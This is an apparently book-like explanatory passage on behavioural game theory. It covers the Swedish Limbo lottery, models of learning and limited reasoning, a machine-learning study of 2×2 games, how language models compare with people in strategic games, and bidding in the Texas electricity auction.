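In January 2007 the Swedish state gambling company Svenska Spel launched a daily game called Limbo. Players paid 10 kronor (about €1) to bet on a whole number from 1 to 99,999. The player with the lowest number that nobody else had picked won at least 100,000 kronor. An employee had invented the game after taking a course in game theory. Economists call it LUPI, for lowest unique positive integer. Robert Östling, Joseph Tao-yi Wang, Eileen Chou and Colin Camerer used it in *Testing Game Theory in the Field* (2011).

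A low number wins only if nobody else picks it. *Online Appendix for "Testing Game Theory in the Field"* solves a version with three players and three numbers, in which each player picks 1 with probability 46.4% and 2 and 3 with probability 26.8% each. A bet on 1 wins if both opponents avoid it, with probability 0.536², or 28.7%. A bet on 2 wins if both opponents pick 1 or both pick 3, with probability 0.464² + 0.268², also 28.7%. The same is true of 3, so no player can gain by switching numbers.

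With thousands of players there are too many combinations to add up in this way. Östling and colleagues therefore assume that the number of players is random and follows a Poisson distribution with mean n. If each player picks number k with probability pₖ, the number of people on k is also Poisson, with mean npₖ, and does not depend on how many people pick any other number. Nobody picks k with probability e^(−npₖ), and exactly one person does with probability npₖe^(−npₖ). A bet on k wins if nobody else picks k and no lower number has exactly one taker, so its chance of winning is

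w(k) = e^(−npₖ) × (1 − np₁e^(−np₁)) × … × (1 − npₖ₋₁e^(−npₖ₋₁))

In equilibrium, k and k + 1 must be equally good bets. The factors for numbers below k appear in both w(k) and w(k + 1), so they cancel, leaving

e^(−npₖ) = e^(−npₖ₊₁) × (1 − npₖe^(−npₖ))

Multiplying both sides by e^(npₖ) and by e^(npₖ₊₁) gives the equilibrium condition:

e^(npₖ₊₁) = e^(npₖ) − npₖ

Each number is therefore slightly less popular than the one before it. Somebody almost always wins and each of the n bets has the same chance, so that chance is about 1/n. A bet on 1 wins with probability e^(−np₁), and setting this equal to 1/n makes np₁ about the natural logarithm of n. Swedes placed 53,783 bets on an average day, so about 11 people should pick 1. The expected number of people per number then falls very slowly, to about 10 at 2,500 and 8 at 5,000, before dropping to almost nothing around 5,500.

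### Seven weeks of bets

Hardly any player can have calculated the equilibrium. *Learning by Similarity-weighted Imitation in Winner-takes-all Games* (Mohlin, Östling and Wang, 2018) gives weekly figures for the first 49 days. It measures overlap by taking the smaller of the predicted and actual shares of bets for each number and adding these up. Even if everyone played the equilibrium strategy, chance variation would limit the overlap to about 0.87.

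| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 6 | Week 7 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number | 4,512 | 2,963 | 2,294 | 2,718 | 2,484 | 2,595 |
| Median number | 1,203 | 1,552 | 1,604 | 2,057 | 1,936 | 2,542 |
| Average winning number | 1,159 | 1,906 | 1,818 | 2,867 | 1,982 | 2,595 |
| Overlap with equilibrium | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

Early on, people bet too often on very low and very high numbers, and too rarely on those between about 3,000 and 5,500. They also avoided round numbers and favoured numbers that matched recent years, so bets clustered around 1900–2000 in every week. Most of the shortfall in the middle range disappeared over time, but bets in the last week still differed from equilibrium by more than chance would explain.

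Some of this movement may not reflect learning. Players could let a computer choose for them, and the data do not show which bets it chose. In the first week the computer drew evenly from 1 to 15,000. After that, it drew only up to about the 90th percentile of recent bets, so the software removed some of the high bets. Groups of players also colluded, which the rules forbade. The Local's *Game stopped after cheat allegations* describes groups that won up to 90,000 kronor at a time by betting together, and Svenska Spel withdrew the game in March. A group that spreads its bets evenly over a block of low numbers makes the overall pattern look more like equilibrium.

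The laboratory version had neither problem. An average of 27 students chose numbers from 1 to 99 for a $7 prize, and after each of 49 rounds they saw only the winning number. Overlap rose from 0.63 in the first seven rounds to 0.74 in rounds 36 to 42, which is as high as equilibrium play would produce. Neither students who described deliberate strategies nor those who knew some game theory earned more than the others, which makes sense if all numbers are equally good bets.

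### What the cognitive hierarchy adds

The cognitive hierarchy model, with noisy choice added, explains the pattern of the early weeks. A one-step player who thinks the others choose at random from all 99,999 numbers expects about one bet for every two numbers. She gives 1 a 58% chance of winning, 2 a 40% chance and 3 a 27% chance, so she bets very low. Two-step players expect many low bets and go a little higher, while random players produce the very high numbers. The middle of the equilibrium range therefore gets too few bets.

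Östling and colleagues estimated τ, the average number of steps, at 1.8 in the first week, close to the 1.5 that Camerer, Ho and Chong had suggested for a new game. The cognitive hierarchy model fitted better than equilibrium in every week. With the numbers grouped in blocks of 500, the researchers could reject equilibrium in all seven weeks but the cognitive hierarchy only in the first two.

The comparison gives the hierarchy an advantage, because its two parameters were re-estimated every week while equilibrium had none to adjust. Estimated τ also climbed to 6.8 by the sixth week. The model cannot represent learning, so τ probably rose because the Swedish public had learned where to bet, not because they had begun to think seven steps ahead.

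### Learning without calculating

The simplest learning rule is reinforcement. A player keeps a score for each option, adds what the option earns each time she chooses it, and chooses high-scoring options more often. Under belief learning, she picks the best response to the other players' average past behaviour.

In 1999 Camerer and Ho combined the two in a model called experience-weighted attraction (EWA). Option j's score after round t is

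Aⱼ(t) = [φN(t−1)Aⱼ(t−1) + wⱼπⱼ(t)] / N(t)

where πⱼ(t) is what the option earned or would have earned in round t, φ is how much the player retains of the past, and N(t) is the weight of her accumulated experience. The weight wⱼ is 1 for the option she chose and δ for the others. Suppose that Rowena, from the café and harbour game, goes to the harbour and finds that Colin has gone to the café. She earns nothing, but the café would have earned her 2. With δ = 0 she learns only from what she earned, which is reinforcement, and this round adds nothing to the café's score. With δ = 1 it adds the full 2. Averaged over many rounds, such scores equal the expected payoffs against Colin's past play, so this is belief learning. With δ = 0.5 the round adds 1.

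These rules can plausibly balance penalty kicks. A kicker who scores more often on one side will shoot there more, and keepers who concede goals there will start to cover that side.

Mohlin and colleagues argue that none of these rules explains the lottery. Reinforcement is far too slow because most players never win and so have nothing to reinforce. Belief learning and EWA require players to know how many people chose each number. Lottery players could find this out with some effort, but the laboratory players never saw it and still approached equilibrium.

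A model in which players copy past winners works better. Each day's winning number gains points, and nearby numbers gain fewer points the further they are from it. Players then choose each number with a probability proportional to its accumulated points.

Copying winning numbers can lead players to equilibrium. A number's chance of winning is proportional to how many people bet on it multiplied by w(k), the chance that any one such bet succeeds. If a number is a better bet than average, its share of wins therefore exceeds its share of bets. People copy it, and the extra bets make it a worse bet. The process can stop only when all numbers are equally good bets, which is the equilibrium.

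When this model starts from the actual first-day bets, its squared error on the lottery data is less than half that of equilibrium. The advantage shrinks to about a fifth if players start by choosing at random. Mohlin and colleagues had designed the rule after seeing the data, so they tested it unchanged on three new games with students in Taipei. It did at least as well as before in two. In the third, a version of the guessing game, it helped only in the first few rounds, because 95% of players had reached the equilibrium by the tenth round.

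### The conditions that the two cases share

Footballers and lottery players played the same game many times under fixed rules and learned the result quickly. A penalty is decided in about a second, and Swedish television reported the winning lottery number every day. Researchers could also specify the payoffs without guessing, because kickers do not care about being fair to the goalkeeper.

Repetition does not teach people the equilibrium unless feedback exposes their mistakes. Players who repeated the takeover problem, or the traveller's dilemma with a small penalty, did not learn it, because their mistakes lost them little money or sometimes earned them some. Some power companies in Texas learned slowly even though they bid in the same market every day. By contrast, a goalkeeper who dives to one side too often concedes goals on the other, and a lottery number that too many players pick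 does not win.

One-off decisions may have clear rules, but they are not repeated, so they provide no timely feedback. A company considering a merger, or a government answering an ultimatum, has no earlier round of the same game to learn from. The outcome may take years to appear and will not show what would have happened under the alternative. Even a close precedent may not help, because poker players and footballers did poorly in unfamiliar games that called for the same skill.

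## Two thousand matrix games: which model predicts best

People who play a game once, with no feedback, cannot learn to play the equilibrium, so predicting their choices requires a model of how they think. Models of limited reasoning, noisy choice and neglect of what others know have each predicted well in games that researchers picked by hand, often because those games expose one particular mistake. That leaves open which model to use for a game nobody has studied. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, using randomly generated games.

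### Generating the games

Each game is a 2×2 matrix game like Rowena and Colin's, in which two players each pick one of two options. The computer filled in the eight payoffs at random with whole numbers from 1 to 50. The researchers then dropped every game without an equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning a cell that neither player would want to leave if the other stayed. They also limited the number of games with a dominant option, one that is at least as good as the other whatever the opponent does, because such games would otherwise have outnumbered the rest. That left 1,208 payoff tables, which the article counts as 2,416 games, one for each player's side of each table.

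In December 2023 the researchers recruited 4,900 Americans on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The 4,673 who finished played 20 games each, with a new opponent every time, and saw no results until the end. They made 93,460 choices, about 39 for each side of each table.

The article's example of what participants saw is this game, with the participant's own payoff first.

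| | Other: C | Other: D |
|---|---|---|
| **You: A** | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| **You: B** | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

The only pure-strategy equilibrium is B and C. A one-step player expects the opponent to choose at random, so her expected payoff is 23.5 from A and 24.5 from B, and she has almost no reason to prefer either. If she dislikes risk, she may well choose A because its two payoffs are closer together. A two-step player works out that a one-step opponent expects 11 from C and only 4.5 from D. She therefore expects C and chooses B, which gives her 34 instead of the 17 she would get from A.

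The behavioural models that Zhu and colleagues fitted combine these elements. Players reason a limited number of steps, they choose by the logit rule, and a parameter α makes each extra point worth less than the one before:

U(x) = (1 − e^(−αx)) / α

Like Wright and Leyton-Brown, the researchers scored each model on games held back from the fitting, here over ten random splits.

### Completeness

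A raw error score means little by itself, because nobody knows how predictable people are. To estimate that, Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network, a flexible statistical model with some 180,000 adjustable numbers in this case, to predict the share of people choosing A directly from the eight payoffs. The network assumes nothing about reasoning. Completeness measures how far a model gets from random guessing towards the network's accuracy:

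completeness = (E_random − E_model) / (E_random − E_network)

E is the average squared error. If a model predicts that 60% will choose A and 70% do, its squared error in that game is 0.1², or 0.01. In the preprint of the same study (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024), the average error is 0.0875 for predicting 50% in every game, 0.0218 for a one-step model with noise and risk aversion, and 0.0073 for the network. The one-step model's completeness is therefore (0.0875 − 0.0218) / (0.0875 − 0.0073), or 82%. The same calculation with R², a second measure of fit, also gives 82%, and the researchers average the two.

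Nash equilibrium scores 24% in the preprint and 22% in the published article. The preprint's method favours Nash because, for Nash alone, it leaves out squared error and uses only R², which here evidently rewards predictions that move in the right direction even when they are far too extreme. Nash's squared error is 0.1625, almost twice that of predicting 50% every time, which gives it a completeness of −94%. In most of these games equilibrium predicts that everybody will choose the same option, and a flat guess of 50% beats that prediction whenever fewer than three-quarters of people do so. Nash predicts poorly on both measures, though how poorly depends heavily on the measure.

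### What raises the score

The next table gives the completeness of the main models. In the right-hand column, neural networks set some of the parameters separately for each game.

| Model | Same parameters in every game | Parameters vary by game |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% | – |
| One step, noise, risk aversion | 82% | 91% |
| Two steps, noise, risk aversion | 79% | 87% |
| Two steps, with a separate belief about others' noise | 86% | 96% |
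| Three steps, with a separate belief about others' noise | 86.5% | 94% |
| QRE, with a separate belief about others' noise | 86% | 95% |
| Mixture of zero to three steps, with a separate belief about others' noise | – | 97% |

The simplest alternative to Nash assumes that players make mistakes, dislike risk and expect their opponent to choose at random. It achieves four-fifths of the network's improvement over Nash. Adding a second step of reasoning makes predictions slightly worse if the model assumes that players think others are exactly as precise as they are, but better if it drops that assumption.

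Modelling more than two steps of reasoning makes little difference. When the parameters are fixed, the two-step model, the three-step model and QRE, which assumes unlimited mutual reasoning, score within half a point of each other. Deep and shallow thinkers have little room to differ in a 2×2 game because each player has only two options. These data therefore cannot show whether people stop after two steps, even though the two-step model scores 96%. The models also describe an average player in each game and do not explain why one person differs from another.

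Letting precision change from game to game brings the larger gain. The models in the right-hand column still assume limited steps and logit choice, but a network sets the precision for each game from its payoffs. With two steps of reasoning, varying only the player's own precision gives 94%, and also varying the precision she expects of others adds only two points. Varying only the expected precision gives 74%, below the 86% of the model that varies neither. People's behaviour cannot explain that drop, because the more flexible model could have copied the fixed one. The network probably overfitted or trained badly, so the 74% is poor evidence about beliefs. The two-point gain is better evidence that people's own noise matters more than the noise they expect from others.

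### From the network to a measure of difficulty

A network that outputs a precision for each game does not explain why people choose more noisily in some games than in others, so the researchers regressed the two-step model's precisions on 18 features of the payoff table. They used LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Seven features kept nonzero weights, and their weighted sum is the study's index of complexity. The preprint lists the weights. A positive weight means that people choose more noisily as the feature increases.

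| Feature of the game | Weight |
|---|---|
| How far the player's best possible payoff exceeds the opponent's | +0.85 |
| Some equilibrium gives both players their highest payoff | −0.80 |
| Variance of the player's own payoffs | +0.40 |
| Steps of reasoning before best responses settle | +0.38 |
| The player's highest possible payoff | +0.30 |
| Excess dissimilarity | +0.28 |
| How far the game is from symmetric, meaning that both players face the same payoffs | −0.09 |

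Excess dissimilarity measures how hard the trade-off between two options is. It is the average size of the payoff gap in each column, minus the gap between the options' average payoffs. In the example game, A is 17 worse than B in one column and 15 better in the other, so the average gap is 16. The options' averages differ by only 1, so the excess is 15. If A beat B in both columns, the excess would be 0 and there would be no trade-off to weigh. The second feature in the table describes Rowena and Colin's game, where meeting at the café is the best outcome for both, so it is easy to agree on without talking.

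Some of these weights may reflect the size of the payoffs rather than difficulty. Estimated precision depends on the scale of the payoffs, so if people judge differences relative to payoff size, a game with large payoffs will have a low estimated precision without being any harder. Four of the seven features grow with the size of the player's own payoffs. The index accounts for only a third of the variation in precision between games, and the same method applied to people's beliefs about others' noise accounts for 2%.

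Thinking time and stated certainty do not depend on payoff units, so they provide useful evidence about the index. People took longer over games that scored higher on the complexity index (a correlation of 0.21). In April 2024 the researchers ran a preregistered follow-up with 500 new games and 1,008 new participants, who stated after each choice how certain they were that it was their best one. People again took longer over complex games (0.23) and felt less certain about them (0.24). As in the first experiment, their choices also responded less to payoff differences in complex games. The index explains only about 5% of the differences between games in thinking time or certainty.

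The follow-up also tested the prediction models on games and people not used to fit them. The squared error was 0.0203 for the fixed one-step model, 0.0160 for the fixed two-step model with separate beliefs, and 0.0102 for the two-step model with varying precision. The models ranked in the same order as before, although the new games came from the same generator and the new players from the same website.

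Combining a theory with machine learning has also worked for decisions without an opponent. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025) describes BEAST-GB, a hybrid that predicts choices between gambles. It generalised well to new experimental settings, where it predicted better than forecasts taken directly from data in other settings.

### The earlier comparison on laboratory data

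Zhu and colleagues built on the work of Wright and Leyton-Brown, who had already compared models of noisy choice with models of limited reasoning on 142 pooled laboratory games. The noise models (QRE and noisy introspection) predicted better in about half of the data sets, and the limited-reasoning models (level-k and the cognitive hierarchy) predicted better in most of the others. The strongest published model, Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson's 1994 quantal level-k, combines noise with limited reasoning. Its success suggests that people both choose noisily and reason only a few steps ahead, and that modelling one of these traits does not make up for leaving out the other.

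The fitted parameters of quantal level-k were odd. Two-step players seemed to think that one-step players chose with a precision of 0.05, but the model estimated the true figure at 0.16. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that two-step players expected noisier play because they knew that some opponents choose at random. Quantal level-k assumes they think everybody takes exactly one step, so it can represent that expectation only by lowering the precision they attribute to one-step players. Wright and Leyton-Brown then tried a cognitive hierarchy model with logit noise, which Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey had proposed. In it, all players have the same precision and know what it is. With two parameters, it predicted new games better than quantal level-k did with five.

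The same doubt applies to the newer study. On average, its two-step model gives players a precision of 9.28 but has them expect a precision of only 1.09 from others. People may underrate each other that much, or they may expect opponents to vary and the model may have only one parameter to represent that belief.

Wright and Leyton-Brown also tested the advice to assume an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning in a new game. From their data, they estimated with 99% probability that this average, the cognitive hierarchy's τ, was between 0.70 and 0.76. A τ of 0.73 implies that 48% of people choose at random. That figure is partly an artefact, because the plain cognitive hierarchy attributes every mistake to a random player. But even with quantal level-k, which allows for mistakes separately, they estimated that 32% of players were at level 0, while researchers using level-k often assume that there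 are none.

QRE predicted worse than quantal level-k on the pooled laboratory data but tied with limited reasoning on the 2×2 games. The laboratory games were larger, with three options per player in 108 of the 142. When there are more options, players who reason to different depths are more likely to choose differently.

### How far the result carries

The study excluded games without a pure-strategy equilibrium, such as matching pennies. Equilibrium requires players to randomise in these games, and Goeree and Holt found some of its largest failures among them. The study also excluded games with private information, more than two players or more than two options per player, so its results don't cover the winner's curse or the guessing game.

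Participants played for small stakes, earning $2 for ten minutes plus a bonus proportional to their points in one randomly drawn game. Picking A when B would have earned 17 points more therefore cost a participant less than one cent on average. One would expect noisy choices from people deciding quickly for such sums. Executives or diplomats may well be less noisy, but the way the construction executives bid suggests they may not be.

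A completeness score also depends on its benchmark. Each game's observed share comes from about 39 choices, so it differs from the true share by chance. Based on the preprint's figures, this variation produces an unavoidable squared error of roughly 0.004. The network's error of 0.0073 is close to that minimum but above it. Measured against a perfect predictor, the one-step model's score would fall from 82% to about 79%. Against a weaker network, it would rise, so researchers can safely compare completeness scores only within one data set.

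### Language models as stand-ins for people

Collecting 93,460 human choices is slow and expensive, so some researchers hope to get similar data from language models, the text-trained networks behind chatbots. Researchers have already used these models to play participants in experiments, and regulators and journalists in a simulation of AI governance.

Manning and Horton's *General Social Agents* (2025) makes the best case for using language models to predict people's choices. They began with the 11–20 game, a version of which Alaoui and Penta had used. Players name a number from 11 to 20 and earn a bonus for naming exactly one less than their opponent. Manning and Horton told copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o to reason to different depths, then searched for the mixture of instructions that best reproduced fewer than 200 human choices. They then defined 883,320 variations on the game, drew 1,500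 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. In the average game, the mixture gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without instructions, 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model and 1.38 times as much as equilibrium.

Of the three, GPT-4o without instructions was the easiest to beat and equilibrium was the hardest, possibly because many of the games had a dominant option. Level-k theory, fitted to human data and applied to new games by a language model, did predict people's choices. Other instructions, such as to act as a historical figure or a Myers-Briggs personality type, sometimes produced choices that matched people's in one version of the game but not in the next.

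By default, language models tend to reason further than people do in a first encounter. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that they chose about 18 on average in guessing games run by Alekseenko and co-authors in 2025. Nagel's students averaged 37 and the *Financial Times* readers 18.9, so the models resembled those readers more than people in general. In an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes, cited in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), participants chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people.

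Language models also differ from people in the spread of their choices. Teo ran six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model under 360 combinations of settings. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, widened the range of its answers. But human answers vary because some people reason further than others, and Teo argues that randomness cannot recreate that mixture. Teo also used a public goods game in which four players each divide 20 tokens between themselves and a shared pot, which returns 0.4 tokens to every player for each token put in. People usually contribute about half at first and less in later rounds. The Qwen models' contributions stayed flat or rose, and did not drop even when the prompt announced the last round.

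That last result does not hold for all language models. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns more within a single round. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half of the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth, when people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time.

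Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, whereas the 25 models scored similarly on coordination and strategic depth. Affonso puts the human rate near 37%, but that average comes from games played once, and the models played repeatedly. The human rate also depends on the experiment's design. In the experiment that *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) uses as its human baseline, people cooperated 9% of the time in a single round and 38% when each round had a 75% chance of leading to another. Cooperation also varies between releases from the same developer. The rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive releases, and the larger GPT-5.4 returned to 48.4%.

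Zheng and colleagues had six language models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, play rock-paper-scissors against two simple programs with fixed habits. People beat both programs. The models beat one and lost to the other, and they adjusted less than people did to the difference between the programs. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with 411 people who had played 300 rounds against one of 15 such programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 detected the programs' patterns sooner than people and won more often, but the smaller GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on.

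Wang and colleagues then searched for short programs that predict each player's next move, using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The best short program for people keeps a running count of the opponent's moves. The programs for the Gemini models count what the opponent plays after each previous move, and the one for GPT 5.1 keeps a still more detailed count. The program for people predicted the language models worse than their own programs did, and vice versa. For both people and language models, the evolved programs also predicted better than an extended version of experience-weighted attraction, Camerer and Ho's learning model.

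Some reported differences between language models and people may be measurement errors. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) rechecked their first results from 1,855 games. A limit on answer length had cut some models off before they replied, and the software had silently recorded a fixed move for each missing reply. This invalidated the published profile of one model and contaminated measurements in all four games. They also warn against comparing a language model's λ with a human estimate, because the fitted value changes with the scale of the payoffs and the temperature setting.

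## Power companies bidding in Texas

A mistake in the online matrix games usually cost the player a cent or less. A company's mistake can cost millions, but it is harder to detect because economists usually see prices and not costs. Their standard method is to assume that the company is playing an equilibrium and work backwards to the costs that would make its prices optimal. If the company has made a mistake, they wrongly attribute its prices to unusual costs. In the Texas electricity market, researchers could measure costs directly and check whether each bid was a best response.

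### The balancing auction

Texas opened its wholesale electricity market in August 2001. Companies that own power plants sell most of their output through private contracts, and a day ahead they tell the grid operator how much they will produce in each hour. These plans never match demand exactly, since an afternoon may turn out hotter than expected, for example. The operator covers the difference, about 2–5% of all power, through a balancing auction. For each hour, every company submits a schedule of how much more or less it would produce at each price, in up to 40 steps. The operator adds up the schedules, finds the price at which the total offered equals the amount needed, and pays that price to every company it calls on. When companies have planned too much output, the winning bidders instead cut production and buy replacement power at the market price to supply their customers.

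Suppose a company can produce extra power for $30 per megawatt-hour. Given its rivals' offers, the operator would need 400 megawatts (MW) from it at a price of $30, and 50 MW less for each dollar above that. If the company raises the price by m dollars, it earns a profit of m × (400 − 50m) dollars an hour. Its profit is highest at m = 4, when it sells 200 MW at $34. On a cooler day, when the operator needs only 200 MW from it at $30, the best choice is to sell 100 MW at $32. The company doesn't need to know which day it will face, because a schedule that offers 50 MW for each dollar above $30 gives the best choice on both.

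The general rule is

p − c = (S − Q) / b

where p is the price, c is the cost of producing one more unit, S is the amount the company offers at that price, and b is how much less the operator needs from it when the price rises by a dollar. Q is the contract position, the power that the company has promised beyond its day-ahead plan. A company that supplies less than Q is a net buyer in the auction, so it should bid below cost to push the price down.

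A company that underestimates its rivals' response offers too little. If the company in the example thinks b is 20, it offers only 20 MW per dollar. On the hot day it sells 114 MW at $35.71 and earns $653 an hour instead of $800. Economists draw price on the vertical axis, so they call such a schedule too steep. A company that offers the same quantity at every price has a vertical schedule.

Researchers could work out every term of the rule. They calculated c from plant efficiency and daily fuel prices, and b from rivals' actual bids. They inferred Q from the point where a company's schedule crosses its own cost curve, because under the rule price equals cost when S equals Q. This inference assumes only that the company knows when it is a buyer and when it is a seller.

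### One good bidder

Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, compared 35 companies' bids on weekday evenings between September 2001 and January 2003 with each company's best response. On their scale, 0% is what a company would have earned by staying out of the auction, and 100% is what it would have earned with its best response.

| Company | Possible gain per hour | Actual gain per hour | Share achieved |
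|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | $4,333 | $3,422 | 79% |
| City of Bryan | $488 | $221 | 45% |
| TXU | $3,159 | $1,243 | 39% |
| Calpine | $2,214 | $820 | 37% |
| City of Garland | $1,019 | $128 | 13% |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | $2,380 | $140 | 6% |

Reliant, the largest seller in the auction, came close to the benchmark, and its bids followed the best-response schedule fairly well. Most of the others bid too steeply. On one evening, Guadalupe offered no extra power until the price reached $33 and no reduction until it fell to $11, although one of its units could have raised or lowered output at a marginal cost of $28. For companies outside the six best performers, changing production would have been profitable in 89% of auctions, but the operator called on them in only 31%.

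Larger companies did better on average, but size was only loosely related to performance. TXU owned more generating capacity than Reliant yet scored half as high, and the small city utility in Bryan did better than TXU. The finding that large companies bid close to the theory therefore depends heavily on Reliant's result.

A best response calculated in hindsight is a fair benchmark because companies could have earned almost as much using information available at the time. The grid operator published the combined bids of all companies two days after each auction, so a company could subtract its own bids to see what its rivals had done. Hortaçsu and Puller calculated that if each company had best-responded to its rivals' bids from three days earlier, the average gain would have been $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 with hindsight.

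Steep bids also waste fuel, because the operator has to call on expensive plants while cheaper ones stand by. Hortaçsu and Puller put the cost of balancing at $29,874 an hour, 27% more than if every company had bid its true cost. The calculation covers only 62 of 220 auctions, mostly from the first six months. They attribute 81% of the excess to companies that hardly took part and the rest to the six best performers, which they treat as using their market power deliberately. Two of the six, TXU and Calpine, achieved less than 40% of their possible gain, so some of the excess attributed to market power may also be due to error.

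### Costs, cables and collusion

Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues argue in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (2019) that changing a plant's output was not expensive enough to explain the steep bids. They counted only plants that were already running, most of the plants that adjusted were flexible gas units, and the companies had software that changed output automatically. Companies with similar plants also bid very differently. One medium-sized company asked too little for its first few hundred megawatts, whereas a hidden adjustment cost would have made it ask for more.

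Congested transmission lines can also prevent a company from selling. The researchers left out the 26% of hours in which congestion split the state into separate markets, but a company might still bid steeply because it expects congestion. That could explain steep bids in areas where congestion limits imports, but companies in areas where it limits exports bid steeply too.

Collusion is unlikely, because many of the steepest bidders offered almost no power and earned nothing from the auction. In a cartel, the few large companies would have had to pay many small ones to stay out. Risk aversion doesn't explain the bids either. The best schedule is the most profitable one whatever demand turns out to be, so even a cautious company would submit it.

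Small stakes are a more plausible explanation, but only for some companies. A market participant told Hortaçsu and Puller that a simple bidding operation would cost about $3 million to set up and $1 million a year, or $114 an hour, to run. The city utility in Denton could have gained at most $31 an hour, so it was right not to set one up. But Guadalupe gave up about $2,240 in a weekday evening hour, and even a tenth of that in the average hour would have covered the running costs. The twelve companies that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied most closely would have earned between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year more by bidding best responses than by staying out.

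Managers may not have known how much profit they were missing. Several bidders told Hortaçsu and Puller that they lacked the resources to check how well their past bids had done, and forgone profits do not appear in a company's accounts. Staff at smaller companies mostly specialised in running the plant. Like the firm that Cyert and March described, these companies kept to a routine as long as no problem forced them to look for something better.

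Performance improved by about 10 percentage points a year, which Hortaçsu and Puller considered slow. Competition did not remove the weak bidders quickly either, since only one of the twelve companies had changed owners by 2005.

### A cognitive hierarchy of companies

To explain these differences, Hortaçsu and colleagues applied the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player best-responds to a mixture of less sophisticated players. They assumed that a level-0 company submits a vertical schedule at its contract position, so it supplies what it has promised its customers and nothing more, whatever the price.

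Suppose three identical companies can each produce power at $30 and have no outstanding contracts. Sellers outside the model offer 20 MW more for each dollar the price rises. A level-1 company thinks its two rivals are level 0 and will offer nothing extra as the price rises, so it expects only those 20 MW per dollar and offers 20 MW per dollar itself. If companies average one step of reasoning, a level-2 company thinks each rival is equally likely to be level 0 or level 1. It expects 10 MW per dollar from each rival and 20 from the outside sellers, 40 in total, so it offers 40 MW per dollar.

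| Level | Extra supply it expects from others, per dollar | Its own offer at $34 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not considered | 0 MW |
| 1 | 20 MW | 80 MW |
| 2 | 40 MW | 160 MW |
| 3 | 52 MW | 208 MW |
| 4 | 56.5 MW | 226 MW |

Each level therefore bids less steeply than the one below. The amounts settle at about 58 MW per dollar, the true best response to this group of companies. The schedules that Hortaçsu and colleagues calculated for the Texas companies follow the same pattern, and levels 4 and 5 are nearly identical.

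The choice of level 0 matters as much here as in the hide-and-seek game. If level-0 companies bid their costs, higher levels would approach the best response from the other side, and no company would bid too steeply. The researchers chose the vertical schedule partly because the companies that earned least were already bidding that way, so the model's fit to those companies is weak evidence for it.

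They also considered QRE and rejected it, because small companies consistently chose unprofitable options. Noise would also make a company bid too steeply on some days and too flatly on others, which the companies did not do.

### What size and education predict

Hortaçsu and colleagues fitted the model to twelve companies that together had 66% of the state's capacity, using 99 auctions between August 2002 and January 2003. They let τ, a company's average number of reasoning steps, depend on its size, and chose the values that brought the predicted schedules closest to the real ones.

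Larger companies reasoned at higher levels. The smallest company was about a tenth the size of the largest. In the model, it has a 50% chance of being level 0, 35% of level 1 and 10% of level 2, an average of about 0.7 steps. Only the largest companies bid roughly as equilibrium predicts.

The researchers then used LinkedIn and other public sources to find out who had run each company's bidding. Having someone with a degree from a member of the Association of American Universities, a group of leading research universities, raised τ by about 45%. A degree in economics, business or finance had a far larger effect, and including it in the model removed most of the effect of company size. Taken literally, the estimates imply that a very small company averages 0.03 steps of reasoning without an economics, business or finance graduate and about 8 with one.

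Coursework is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Seven of the twelve companies had someone with such a degree and five did not, so any other difference between the two groups would look like an effect of education. The companies with such an employee probably also had proper trading operations. When the researchers visited some of the companies in 2004, the larger ones had trading floors, several employees with PhDs and custom software. Slides by Hortaçsu and colleagues contrast a trader at a company with about 18,000 MW, who had previously worked in energy trading, with one at a city utility with about 500 MW, who had spent most of a long career operating the power system.

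### Tests on data the model had not seen

A nuclear plant went offline in October and November 2002, removing about 2,300 MW from the market. Everyone could see that the remaining power would be more expensive, so each company could expect weaker competition and should have bid more steeply. The three largest companies did, but the three smallest responded to changes in their own costs and not to the outage. This evidence doesn't depend on the assumption about level 0, and it supports the idea that small companies ignored their rivals.

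Hortaçsu and colleagues also re-estimated the model without the outage period and used it to predict each company's profits during the outage. The predictions explained 56% of the variation in actual profits, compared with 25% for a model in which every company best-responds to its rivals' actual bids. The hierarchy model distinguished companies only by size.

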